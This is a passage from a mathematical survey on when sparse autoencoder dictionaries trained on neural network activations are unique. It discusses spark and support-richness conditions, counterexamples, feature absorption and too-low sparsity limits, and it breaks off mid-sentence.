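All the results so far need data on every support. With d = 4,096 concepts and s = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. A trillion tokens of text could contain at most 10¹² of them. Most of the rest would be absurd combinations, such as forty unrelated topics, languages and file formats in a single passage. If some concepts exclude each other, like the four features in the example from Bricken and colleagues, even unlimited text would not cover every support. The concepts of a real network therefore cannot plausibly satisfy the condition in this form.

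But the proof assumes much more than it uses. To isolate concept i, it needs only a few supports that have just i in common. Garfinkle and Hillar build their theorem on this observation. They require a collection of supports in which every concept appears equally often and, for each concept, no other concept is in all the supports that contain it.

Such collections can be small. If the d concepts are arranged in a circle, every run of s neighbours can serve as a support. This takes d supports, so 4,096 rather than 3 × 10⁹⁶ when d = 4,096. If s is the square root of d, the concepts can instead be arranged in a square grid, with the rows and columns as supports. For d = 4,096 and s = 64, this takes 128 supports, and each concept is the only one shared by its row and column.

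The requirement still rules out some cases. If a network had one concept for Hebrew and another for Hebrew poetry, every support that contained the second would presumably contain the first, so no collection of supports could separate Hebrew poetry from Hebrew.

Using fewer supports does not necessarily reduce the number of samples needed. A competitor may still use any of its N supports, so the pigeonhole argument requires (s − 1)N + 1 samples on each support that occurs. The table gives the resulting totals, using the circular arrangement for Garfinkle and Hillar.

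| Result | Dictionary that must satisfy a spark condition | Sufficient samples | d = 6, s = 2 | d = 4,096, s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | generating and competing | (s + 1)N | 45 | 1 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, chosen strengths | generating | sN² | 450 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths | generating | (s + 1)N | 45 | 1 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | generating, on the supports that occur | d(s − 1)N + d | 96 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
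| Squires and Ravikumar | generating and competing | whole distribution | unlimited | unlimited |

These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but far fewer samples may often be enough. If a competitor's codes used only 4,096 different supports, the pigeonhole argument would require 39 × 4,096 + 1 = 159,745 samples on each occurring support, or about 650 million in all, which is a practical amount of text. In simulations with small collections of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success approached one with a small fraction of the worst-case number of samples. They leave open how many samples are necessary, and they cite hardness results that cast doubt on whether a practical number is always enough.

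Identifiability requires far fewer samples when there is no superposition. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) studies dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions (d ≤ p) and shows that on the order of d³/(d − s)² samples are enough if they are spread well over the subspaces that d − 1 atoms span. If a tenth of the entries in each code are zero, this number grows only in proportion to d. The result suggests that the binomial coefficients in the larger sample counts come partly from the method of proof, although nobody has shown that so few samples are enough when d > p.

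### When the spark condition fails

Limiting the supports also allows a weaker assumption about G. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in five dimensions with s = 2. The first five columns are the coordinate directions and the sixth is g₆ = g₁ + g₃ + g₅. These four columns are dependent, so the spark is 4 and the spark condition fails. Since g₁ + g₃ = g₆ − g₅, two different pairs of concepts can produce the same vector. But if the only pairs that occur are neighbours on a circle, concepts 1 and 3 are never active together, so this ambiguity never arises and the dictionary is still unique. Similarly, the "king" and "queen" relation would cause ambiguity only if both of the combinations it equates occurred.

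Even where codes are ambiguous, the dictionary may be recoverable in a weaker sense. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) shows that, with unlimited data, a particular training criterion has a local maximum close to the generating dictionary even when more atoms are active than the spark allows. The active strengths must not be too small compared with the mutual coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms. In the most favourable case, the number of active atoms can be of the order of p. But a local result doesn't rule out a quite different dictionary that fits as well or better.

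### Noise and surplus atoms

Real dictionaries never reconstruct activations exactly, but with unlimited data, noise of a known kind is not an obstacle. Squires and Ravikumar show that if Gaussian noise with a known covariance is added to the activations, the noisy distribution still determines the noiseless one. Adding independent noise multiplies the distribution's Fourier transform by that of the noise. A Gaussian's Fourier transform is never zero, so we can divide it out.

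Garfinkle and Hillar prove a stability theorem for finite samples. If a competing dictionary of the right size reproduces every sample to within ε, and ε is below a threshold, then each of its atoms, after reordering and rescaling, is within Kε of a column of G. The codes are then also close to the true ones. The constant K depends on G, on the supports and on how varied the strengths are.

The threshold is necessary. Suppose G is the identity matrix and each sample contains one concept at strength 1. A dictionary could merge the first two concepts into a single atom halfway between them. It would reproduce each of those two with an error of 1/√2, about 0.71, and every other concept exactly. The theorem rules out this merger only when ε is below 1/√2. The bound on ε must also hold for every sample, whereas people who train sparse autoencoders usually report an average error.

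The theorem also covers dictionaries with too many atoms, which is the usual situation when d is unknown. The example of six directions in four dimensions shows how this works when the data occupy only the six planes spanned by neighbours on a circle. A competing dictionary needs two atoms in each plane, so it has twelve places to fill. An atom can count for two planes only if it lies on the line where they cross, and no atom can count for three. With six atoms, every atom must therefore lie on a crossing line, with one atom on each line, so the dictionary contains all six concepts. With seven atoms, at least five must lie on crossing lines, but the other two can point anywhere within their planes. With twelve, each plane can have two arbitrary atoms of its own, so the dictionary need not contain any of the concepts.

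In general, if each concept appears in r supports of the collection and the dictionary has m atoms, the theorem guarantees the recovery of d − (r − 1)(m − d) concepts, as long as this number is positive. In the circular arrangement with d = 4,096 and s = 40, each concept appears in 40 supports, so the theorem guarantees only one concept when the dictionary has 105 surplus atoms and none when it has 106. In the 64-by-64 grid, each concept appears in only two supports, so the guarantee holds until the dictionary has twice as many atoms as there are concepts.

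## What the sparse autoencoder model class leaves out

The uniqueness theorem covers a class of models, but ordinary training does not stay within that class. Squires and Ravikumar also define the class that sparse autoencoders work with, which they describe as a relaxation of the theorem's class.

| | Class with the uniqueness theorem | Sparse autoencoder class |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts active at once | at most s | at most s |
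| Mixing rule | z = Gc, without noise | z = Gc, without noise |
| Mixing matrix | any p-by-d matrix with spark greater than 2s | any p-by-d matrix |
| Concept distribution | gives positive probability to every support and to every region of positive volume within it | any distribution over s-sparse vectors |

Squires and Ravikumar discuss the difference in the third row but not the one in the fourth, which follows from their definitions. They say they assume strictly positive densities in that part of the paper to keep it informal, which could be read as restoring support richness. But ordinary training imposes no such condition on the codes, so the definition as written is closer to practice.

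The larger class contains every model in the smaller one, and also allows matrices with repeated columns or a column of zeros, and distributions under which some concept never occurs. The column of a concept that never occurs can be anything, so the larger class as a whole is not identifiable. That ambiguity is harmless, but it would matter if concepts that do occur were ambiguous too.

A trained autoencoder gives a model of this kind, with its decoder D as the mixing matrix and the distribution of its encoder's codes as the concept distribution. If every code has at most s non-zero entries and every reconstruction is exact, this model reproduces the activation distribution and so fits it as well as the true model does. TopK with k = s guarantees the limit on non-zero entries, whereas an L1 penalty only encourages it. Squires and Ravikumar note that ReLU and TopK autoencoders also exclude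 negative strengths, which makes the class somewhat smaller.

### Where the proof stops

The uniqueness theorem is based on a more general result of Squires and Ravikumar about when equal activation distributions imply a translation between two sets of concepts. The result requires the mixing rules in the class to be "Blackwell reducible", which means that each rule works in two stages. First, a one-to-one function turns the concept vector into an intermediate quantity. Then a noise process, the same for all rules in the class, turns that quantity into an activation. Different distributions of the intermediate quantity must always produce different distributions of activations.

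Otherwise, two models can explain the same data with concepts that do not translate into each other, as their example with noisy mixing shows. Suppose there are only two possible activations, U and V. In the first model, concept A is present three-quarters of the time and produces U with probability 2/3, while concept B is present the rest of the time and always produces V. In the second model, concepts C and D are equally common and produce U with probability 3/4 and 1/4, respectively. Both models produce U half the time. But no mixture of C and D can reproduce B, because B never produces U and every such mixture produces it at least a quarter of the time. Similarly, no mixture of A and B can reproduce C, because every such mixture produces U at most two-thirds of the time.

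For linear mixing without noise, the second stage does nothing, and the condition requires only that every G in the class be one-to-one on s-sparse vectors, which is equivalent to G having spark greater than 2s. The sparse autoencoder class contains matrices that fail this requirement, so the general result does not apply to it.

Less is lost than in the noisy example, because without noise a concept vector from the first model can always be translated into one from the second. The translation computes the vector's activation and picks at random, with suitable probabilities, one of the second model's concept vectors that produce the same activation. But this may send one concept vector to several others. The rest of the uniqueness proof, which shows that the translation is linear on each support and maps single concepts to single concepts, requires the translation to be a one-to-one function.

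Without support richness, the proof fails at a later step, because the activations from a support may fill only part of its subspace, or there may be too few supports to isolate each concept.

### Unique without the spark condition

A gap in a proof is not a counterexample. Garfinkle and Hillar's dictionary in five dimensions, which is unique even though its spark is too low, already illustrates this, but it relies on certain pairs of concepts never occurring together. A smaller example works even if every pair occurs. Let p = 3, d = 4 and s = 2, with the columns

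g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (0, 1, 0), g₃ = (0, 0, 1), g₄ = (1, 1, 1)

Any three of these are independent, so the spark is 4, which is not greater than 2s. G is not one-to-one on 2-sparse vectors, because g₁ + g₂ = g₄ − g₃.

If the strengths vary freely, the activations fill six planes, one for each pair of concepts. Each concept's line lies in three of these planes, and every other line lies in at most two. A competing dictionary with four atoms has only six pairs of atoms, so each pair must span one of the planes, and each atom must lie in three of them. Only the lines of the four concepts do, so the dictionary is unique up to order and scale.

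The codes are also unique with probability one. An activation has two codes only where two planes that share no concept cross, as at g₁ + g₂. When the concept strengths vary freely, an activation has probability zero of landing on any of the three lines where this happens.

The same reasoning shows when a low spark makes codes ambiguous. If some set of s + 1 or fewer columns is linearly dependent, two different supports span the same subspace, and almost every activation in that subspace has at least two codes. If the smallest dependent set has between s + 2 and 2s columns, ambiguous activations exist where the subspaces of different supports intersect, but they have probability zero. Noise makes this second case worse because activations near an intersection become hard to distinguish from those on it.

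### A concept that duplicates two others

A real counterexample therefore needs a smaller dependent set. Let g₁ and g₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, let g₃ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2, and let s = 2. The activation g₁ + g₂ now has two permitted codes. Either concepts 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, or concept 3 alone is active with strength √2. Other activations in the same plane have three:

3g₁ + g₂ = 2g₁ + √2g₃ = 3√2g₃ − 2g₂

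This gives two rival models. The first can have any concept distribution that satisfies support richness. The second modifies that distribution: whenever concepts 1 and 2 are active with strengths a and b, it replaces the code, with probability 1/2, by one with strength a − b for concept 1 and √2b for concept 3. This replacement leaves the activation unchanged, so both models have the same activation distribution. They also use the same G and satisfy support richness, but they differ in how often concept 3 is active. Reordering and rescaling cannot remove this difference, because no two of the three columns are parallel.

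The choice of code also changes the result of an edit. Removing concept 3 from the activation g₁ + g₂ changes nothing under the first code but removes the whole activation under the second. Banning negative strengths does not help, because both codes are already non-negative.

The directions can still be identifiable when the codes are not. If concepts 1, 2 and 3 also occur with several other concepts, the planes for those pairs still intersect along g₁, g₂ and g₃. But a more severe failure of the spark condition makes the directions unidentifiable too. With p = 2 and s = 2, any three directions in the plane can reproduce every possible activation, as long as no two are parallel.

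The number of columns that can cause this kind of ambiguity grows with s. For s = 40, a relation among any 41 or fewer concept directions is enough to cause it. If the relation "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" held exactly, an input with "man", "woman" and "queen" active could equally well be described as having "king", "woman" and "queen" active, with different strengths.

### Concepts that always occur together

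In the second counterexample G may satisfy the spark condition. Suppose that all the Hebrew in the training text is poetry and all the poetry is in Hebrew. Concept 1 (Hebrew) and concept 2 (poetry) are then always active together, although their strengths vary independently. Choose any invertible 2-by-2 matrix A and make two changes:

(c₁, c₂) becomes A(c₁, c₂), and [g₁ g₂] becomes [g₁ g₂]A⁻¹

The two changes cancel in the activation, and the number of active concepts does not rise. So the new model belongs to the sparse autoencoder class and fits perfectly. Its basic concepts could be, for example, "Hebrew plus poetry" and "Hebrew minus poetry". The activations determine the plane that g₁ and g₂ span, but not the two directions within it.

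If the original matrix has a spark greater than 2s, the remixed matrix does too, unless one of the new directions is among finitely many exceptional ones. A high spark in the learned dictionary therefore isn't evidence that this ambiguity is absent.

This time, banning negative strengths does restrict the alternatives. The two concepts' joint contribution then fills the wedge between g₁ and g₂, and any alternative pair of atoms must span a wedge that contains it. The pair g₁ − g₂ and g₂ qualifies; for example, 3g₁ + g₂ = 3(g₁ − g₂) + 4g₂. The pair g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ does not, because any input with more of concept 2 than of concept 1 would need a negative strength. Many wider wedges still qualify, and reconstruction error alone does not favor the narrowest.

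If the dependence runs one way, only one of the directions becomes ambiguous. Suppose the text also contains Hebrew prose, while poetry still occurs only in Hebrew. Concept 1 now occurs without concept 2, which can fix its direction. But for any number t,

c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ = (c₁ − tc₂)g₁ + c₂(g₂ + tg₁)

so the poetry direction can contain any amount of the Hebrew direction. Someone who steered a model along the learned poetry direction might also be making its output more or less Hebrew.

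Even less can be recovered when the concepts' strengths depend on each other. If concepts 1 and 2 always occur together with equal strengths, g₁ and g₂ appear in the activations only as multiples of g₁ + g₂. The activations then don't determine even the plane spanned by g₁ and g₂, and a single atom can represent both concepts.

All of these facts depend on both the network and the body of text. Different text that includes English poetry and Hebrew prose could make the same network's concepts identifiable.

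### Counting subspaces

In each counterexample, the true model violates one of the two dropped conditions. If the true model meets both, enlarging the class does not affect identifiability. The argument compares a true model whose G has spark greater than 2s and whose concept distribution satisfies support richness with any model from the sparse autoencoder class that has the same d, s and activation distribution. It assumes nothing else about the second model's matrix G′ or concept distribution.

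1. Let N be the number of supports with exactly s concepts. The true activations fill N subspaces of dimension s. These are all different, because any s + 1 columns of G are independent.

2. The competitor also has N supports of size s, and each spans a subspace of dimension at most s. Finitely many smaller subspaces cannot fill a larger one, so each true subspace must equal the span of one of the competitor's supports. There are N subspaces to account for and N supports to do it with, so none is left over. Any s atoms of G′ are therefore independent and span one of the true subspaces.

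3. Pick s − 1 atoms of G′. Add one more atom, then swap that atom for a different one. This gives two true subspaces, with different supports. Since G has a spark greater than 2s, the two subspaces have in common only what their shared concepts span. They both contain the s − 1 atoms, so they must share exactly s − 1 concepts, and those concepts span the same subspace as the atoms.

4. Repeat the third step with s − 2 atoms, then s − 3, and so on. At the end, each single atom lies on the line of a single concept, and different atoms lie on different lines.

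G′ therefore equals G up to the order and scale of its columns, so G′ also has a spark greater than 2s, which makes the codes unique as well.

The argument extends Hillar and Sommer's theorem from finite samples to whole distributions. Their pigeonhole argument supplies the second step, and their main lemma supplies the last two. Garfinkle and Hillar, whose theorem needs far fewer supports, also restrict only the size of the competing dictionary, because it is difficult to make a dictionary satisfy the spark condition at every step of training.

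The second step is easy to overlook. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version of the result, in which two autoencoders with small errors must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. Their original proof assumed that each support of the first autoencoder comes with a varied batch of k samples, but it needed a varied batch whose samples also share a support in the second autoencoder. They found the gap after the paper was accepted, while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

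They repaired it with a stronger assumption about the first autoencoder's strengths. On each support, the strengths must spread over a region of positive volume, with a probability density above a fixed positive level throughout. The second autoencoder has only finitely many supports, so at least one covers enough of this region to contain a varied batch. The assumption fails if the activations locally have fewer than k degrees of freedom, as when two concepts keep a fixed ratio. Nelson and colleagues regard such cases as pathological.

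The counting argument works whether the true model or the learned one meets its two conditions. If a learned model fits exactly and meets both conditions, every other model in the class that fits exactly, including the true one, must match it. Garfinkle and Hillar therefore suggest testing the learned model itself. But this still assumes that the true model is linear and has the same d and s as the learned one.

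### Wrong numbers and inexact fits

Researchers choose the number of atoms and the sparsity level without knowing d or s. The consequences of a wrong choice depend on whether the value is too high or too low.

A sparsity limit below s makes an exact fit impossible, because subspaces of lower dimension cannot fill the true ones. A limit of s + 1 lets a wrong dictionary fit exactly, whatever G is. Replacing the directions of any two concepts, say "cat" and "car", with their sum and difference gives such a dictionary. Inputs that contain both concepts still need at most two atoms for them, inputs that contain only one need two atoms instead of one, and the codes for all other inputs stay the same, so no code has more than s + 1 non-zero entries. With a limit of 2s, one could group all the concepts into pairs and mix every pair in this way.

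In such cases the true model may still have a high enough spark for the larger limit, but it lacks support richness at that limit because no input has s + 1 active concepts. The data therefore do not constrain how the autoencoder uses the extra non-zero entry it is allowed.

The number of atoms behaves similarly. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, under their conditions, no dictionary with fewer than d atoms fits well enough to meet their error bound. Extra atoms, on the other hand, can let a dictionary leave out a concept altogether. For the six directions in four dimensions, consider the ten atoms

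g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄, g₅, g₁ + g₆, g₂ + g₆, g₃ + g₆, g₄ + g₆, g₅ + g₆

An input with concepts 1 and 6 at strengths a and b has the code a − b on the atom g₁ and b on the atom g₁ + g₆. An input with only concept 6 has a code that subtracts g₁ from g₁ + g₆. Every activation has an exact code with at most two non-zero entries, but no atom points along g₆.

When all fifteen pairs occur, the smallest dictionary that can fit exactly while leaving out one of the six concepts has ten atoms. An atom that is not on a concept's line lies in at most one of the planes, so leaving out concept 6 takes a separate atom for each of its five partners. The general bound of Garfinkle and Hillar, applied to the six pairs of neighbours on a circle, guarantees only five of the six concepts for a dictionary with seven atoms and three for one with nine.

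No autoencoder trained on a real network fits exactly. Nelson and colleagues trained a standard TopK autoencoder with k = 40 and 4,096 atoms on Pythia-160M activations scaled to unit length. The mean squared error was 0.166, so the root-mean-square error was about 41 per cent of an activation's length.

Their approximate theorem tolerates some error, but much less than this. It requires the error on every input to be at most

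ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

Here δ measures how far the atoms used in any two inputs' codes are from being perpendicular, α depends only on δ, and ζ measures how varied the codes are. In the most favourable case, δ = 0 and α = 1, so the limit is ζ/(24√k). On unit-length activations, ζ cannot be much more than 1, so for k = 40 the limit is at most about 0.7 per cent of an activation's length, roughly a sixtieth of the measured error.

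The limit is probably stricter than necessary. On artificial data made from random directions, the best autoencoder had a root-mean-square error of about 3 per cent, which is also over the limit, yet its dictionaries agreed almost perfectly from run to run. But an error of 41 per cent is much larger, and the theorem does not guarantee that two dictionaries with an error that large resemble each other.

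### One dictionary, two encoders

Even if two sparse autoencoders had the same dictionary, their codes could differ. Nelson and colleagues prove that for any k of at least 2, given at least k dimensions and at least k + 2 atoms, there is a dictionary that allows this for every continuous encoder whose codes have at most k non-zero entries. For each such encoder, a second continuous encoder meets the same sparsity limit and error bound but uses a different support on at least one input. The result assumes that some reconstruction has a component in a particular plane.

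Their construction starts with k perpendicular unit atoms e₁ to eₖ. Two further atoms lie in the plane of the last two, between them, and all remaining atoms lie anywhere in the subspace that the first k span. For k = 2 one can take

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The point (3, 3) is then both 3e₁ + 3e₂ and √5d₃ + √5d₄. The two codes have no atom in common.

For any first encoder, the reconstructions lie in that k-dimensional subspace, so one can write each of them using either the first k atoms or the first k − 2 atoms and the two extra ones. Both options leave every reconstruction unchanged, so the error on each input stays the same. Wherever a reconstruction has a component in the special plane, the two new codes have different supports, so at least one of them differs from the original code.

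Nelson and colleagues state in the main text that the supports differ with positive probability. The formal version, which they checked in Lean, concerns individual inputs, but a short argument extends it to probabilities. If the reconstruction has a component in the special plane with probability q, at least one of the two new encoders differs from the original with probability q/2 or more.

The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist but does not establish how common they are. All the atoms lie in one k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40 and p = 768, such a dictionary could not represent anything in the other 728 dimensions, so training would probably not produce it. The second encoder may also need negative strengths, and it need not be a single linear map followed by TopK, so a standard autoencoder might be unable to implement it.

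A measurement in the same paper gives an idea of how much trained dictionaries differ from the constructed one. For each input, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k atoms with the largest responses, form the matrix of their inner products, and score them by the average squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. Perpendicular atoms score 0, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions score about 0.10. In the constructed dictionary, 2k atoms share k dimensions, so at least half the eigenvalues are zero and the score is at least 1. The standard TopK dictionary scored 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on DINOv2, a vision model.

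Trained dictionaries are much closer to random directions than to the constructed example. This makes extreme ambiguity unlikely for typical inputs, but milder forms are still possible. With a score of 0.183, as many as 12 of the 80 eigenvalues could be zero, and even one zero means the 80 atoms are dependent.

### The premises compared

The table lists each premise of the counting argument, what people who train sparse autoencoders do about it, and what can go wrong if it is false.

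| Premise | Sparse autoencoder practice | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are linear mixtures of concepts | The decoder is linear, whatever the network does | There may be no true columns to recover, and the atoms describe an approximation |
| Known s | People choose k or the strength of the L1 penalty | Too low a limit prevents an exact fit, and a limit of s + 1 allows any two concepts to be remixed |
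| Known d | People choose the number of atoms, usually many times p | Too few atoms prevent an exact fit, and enough surplus atoms allow a dictionary to omit concepts |
| Spark of G greater than 2s | Standard training neither enforces nor checks it | Different supports can give the same activation, and do so with positive probability if s + 1 or fewer columns are dependent |
| Support richness | It depends on the network and the text, and training does not test it | Concepts that always occur together can be remixed, and one that occurs only alongside another has no fixed direction |
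| Exact fit | Training lowers the average error but leaves a substantial remainder | The argument does not apply, and its approximate versions need much smaller errors than those measured on real networks |

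## What the training objective prefers when several dictionaries fit

When several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, only the sparsity term of the L1 loss differs between them, so the loss is lowest for the dictionary whose codes have the smallest L1 norm. Sometimes that is the dictionary that generated the data, as when two concepts always occur together with freely varying strengths. Atoms that span a wider wedge than g₁ and g₂ then reconstruct the data equally well but have a higher L1 penalty. If g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular, the wider pair (g₁ − g₂)/√2 and g₂ describes 3g₁ + g₂ with strengths 3√2 and 4, a total of 8.2, while g₁ and g₂ need only 4. The narrowest wedge that contains the data always has the lowest penalty, because describing either g₁ or g₂ with the atoms of a wider one takes a total strength of at least 1.

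The narrowest wedge can also be narrower than the true one. If both strengths always lie between 1 and 2, every activation lies between the directions 2g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + 2g₂. Unit atoms along these two directions reconstruct g₁ + g₂ with an L1 penalty of 1.49, compared with 2 for the true concepts. Both dictionaries have two atoms and fit exactly, so minimising the L1 penalty selects the wrong one.

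### A spare atom for a frequent pair

Surplus atoms create more opportunities of this kind, as Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* If two perpendicular concepts of strength 1 each occur alone on 10 per cent of inputs and together on another 10 per cent, then with the atoms g₁ and g₂ the average number of active atoms and the average L1 norm are both 0.4. Adding the atom (g₁ + g₂)/√2 lets one atom represent both concepts when they occur together. On those inputs the number of active atoms falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 norm from 2 to √2, which lowers the averages to 0.3 and about 0.34.

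An atom for the pair can displace the atom for a real concept. Suppose the dictionary has room for only three atoms, and a third perpendicular concept sometimes occurs alone with strength 1. With λ = 0.1, leaving out the third concept raises the loss by 0.90 on each input that contains it. Including an atom for the pair lowers the loss by 0.056 on each input that contains the pair. If the pair is more than about sixteen times as common as the third concept, the dictionary with the pair atom has a lower average loss than the true dictionary.

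If the two strengths vary, adding the joint atom still lowers the L1 penalty. For ag₁ + bg₂ with a larger than b, a code can put b√2 on the joint atom and a − b on g₁. This uses two atoms, as before, but lowers the penalty by about 0.59b. More atoms, each for a different ratio of a to b, would lower it further. By the triangle inequality, the penalty of an exact code with unit-length atoms is at least the length of the activation, and a single atom in the activation's direction reaches this minimum. With enough atoms, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one for every direction in which data occur.

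Till used this argument to explain feature splitting, in which an atom from a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an atom for "the" in mathematical prose in their 512-atom dictionary, while their 16,384-atom dictionary had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that larger dictionaries might be converging on finer true features. Till proposed that the network has separate concepts for the word and for each subject, and that the larger dictionary has room for more of their combinations. Both accounts predict splitting, so observing it is not evidence for one over the other.

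### A child that never occurs without its parent

When one concept occurs only alongside another, the sparser description needs no extra atom. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) study this case in *A is for Absorption*. In their artificial data, a parent concept is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and a child concept is active on 5 per cent, always together with the parent. The two concepts have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when active.

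| | Share of inputs | Atoms g₁ and g₂ | Atoms g₁ and (g₁ + g₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 on g₁ | 1 on g₁ |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 on each atom | √2 on the second atom |
| Average number of active atoms | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 cost | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In the dictionary with the lower training loss, the first atom points exactly along the parent's direction but is inactive whenever the child is present. The second atom represents the parent and child together. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern feature absorption, and their autoencoder learned it. When the four concepts in the data were independent, the same autoencoder recovered all of them.

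They also prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty without harming reconstruction. They replace the child's atom with g₂ + δg₁ and show that the penalty for an input with both concepts is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ grows from 0 to 1. This overstates the reduction, because the new atom is longer than 1. With unit-length atoms the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to √2.

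The same calculation applies to Hebrew and Hebrew poetry, where the poetry atom can contain any amount of the Hebrew direction and still allow an exact fit. The L1 penalty keeps falling as that amount rises, so it is lowest when the poetry atom contains as much Hebrew as non-negative codes permit. If Hebrew is always at least half as strong as poetry, for example, the poetry atom that fits exactly with the lowest penalty points along g₂ + ½g₁.

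Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's atom had strength 0.22 on an input where both concepts had strength 1, and zero once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, where the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent's atom had strength 0.67 when both were present and 1 when the parent was alone. The autoencoder therefore mixed the two concepts even though they sometimes occurred separately, as support richness would require.

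Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They examined Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary has an atom that detects words starting with S fairly well but does not activate on "short". Another atom, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. This atom's cosine similarity to the direction of a linear classifier for the letter S is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's. But it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main atom usually does on its words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting the "short" atom strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the researchers had removed the S component from the atom, deleting what was left had no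 significant effect.

Every dictionary tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more of it. The measure counts only cases in which the main atoms do not activate at all and a single other atom dominates, so it probably underestimates the rate. It also assumes that the classifier's direction is the true concept, which is reasonable for spelling but hard to justify for concepts that nobody can label in advance.

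TopK autoencoders also absorb concepts, even though they have no L1 penalty. This is probably because describing two concepts with one atom frees another of the k active atoms, which the encoder can use to reduce the error elsewhere.

### Too few active atoms

If the sparsity limit is lower than the number of active concepts, even the reconstruction error is lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. In an example with k = 1, two perpendicular concepts have strength 1, and concept 1 appears alone twice as often as it appears with concept 2. With the true atoms, the squared error is 1 on each input that contains both concepts. Tilting the first atom towards g₂ by a small angle θ reduces this error by about 2θ and adds only about θ² to the error on each input with concept 1 alone. The best tilt is 22.5 degrees, which cuts the total error by 41 per cent.

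Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general form of this result. When an autoencoder's limit on active atoms is below the true average number of active concepts, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. In one experiment, they started an autoencoder at the correct solution for five concepts, of which two were active on average, and set the limit to 1.8. Four were correlated with the fifth. Training moved the atoms for those four towards the fifth concept when the correlation was positive and away from it when the correlation was negative.

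A larger test had 50 perpendicular concepts in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. With a limit of 5 active atoms, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. Someone who followed the common practice of comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the true dictionary. A limit of 18 also produced mixed atoms, but many of the others were still correct. At a limit of 11, the autoencoder recovered all 50 concepts, even though they were correlated.

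The true number of active atoms is unknown for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, which was lowest in their artificial data when the limit on active atoms was correct. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 atoms were active. Classifiers that used only a few atoms also worked best on dictionaries with about 200 active atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public dictionaries are too sparse, since many have fewer than 100 active atoms.

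The evidence for a limit of 200 active atoms is suggestive at best. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a long range above 200. In earlier work on first letters, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest atoms in Gemma's dictionaries with 25 to 100 active, depending on the layer, though they cautioned against treating this as an optimum. Different concepts may also need different limits. With 750 active atoms, the atoms' responses suggested that the limit was too high for some and too low for others.

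### Conditions on an optimal dictionary

While these examples compare particular dictionaries, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies what properties every optimum must have, without assuming that concepts generated the data. He uses the L1 loss with non-negative codes and unit-length atoms. He also optimizes the code for each input directly instead of computing it with an encoder, so an encoder's limitations don't affect the result.

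For two atoms, one of his conditions uses the second atom's strength on each input, shifted to have mean zero and rescaled so that the lowest value is −1. At a local optimum, minus the cosine of the angle between the atoms must lie within the range of these values on inputs where the first atom is inactive. The same must hold with the atoms exchanged.

Suppose the first atom is a parent and the second is its child. The child is inactive whenever the parent is, so the only value in the range is −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two atoms must be parallel. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate atoms for a parent and its child. After absorption, the atoms are never active together, and the condition is easy to meet. With the frequencies in the table above, minus the cosine is −0.71, which lies within both relevant ranges, −1 to 4 and −1 to 19. Splitting a parent into mutually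 exclusive subcategories satisfies the condition in the same way.

A missing parent atom is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a parent concept, because the loss would remove the atom whether or not the network has the concept. Dorrell checked about 3,700 frequently active atoms of a sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 small and found no pair that violated the condition on the kind of text used in training. The same dictionary violated it on French, German and code. Atoms that were separate in English could become parent and child on other text.

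The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the child occurs alone even occasionally, the range can become wide enough for separate atoms to satisfy the condition, but Chanin and colleagues still found partial absorption then. The use of a real encoder and its convergence to a local minimum of its loss may both contribute to the difference.

Dorrell also examines very wide dictionaries. As λ approaches zero, the smallest dictionary that reaches the global optimum has one atom for each ray (a half-line from a central point) on which the data lie. He trained 30 atoms on points that formed a cross in the plane, and only four became active, one for each arm. Surplus atoms are harmless there because only one concept occurs at a time. When two concepts vary independently, each ratio of their strengths gives a different ray, and adding atoms keeps lowering the loss until every ray in the sample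 has its own atom. At a larger λ, adding atoms stops helping sooner, once every reconstruction error is small enough.

### Recovery when concepts rarely coincide

If almost every active input contains only one concept, most of these incentives disappear. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a recovery theorem for this limit. They assume that

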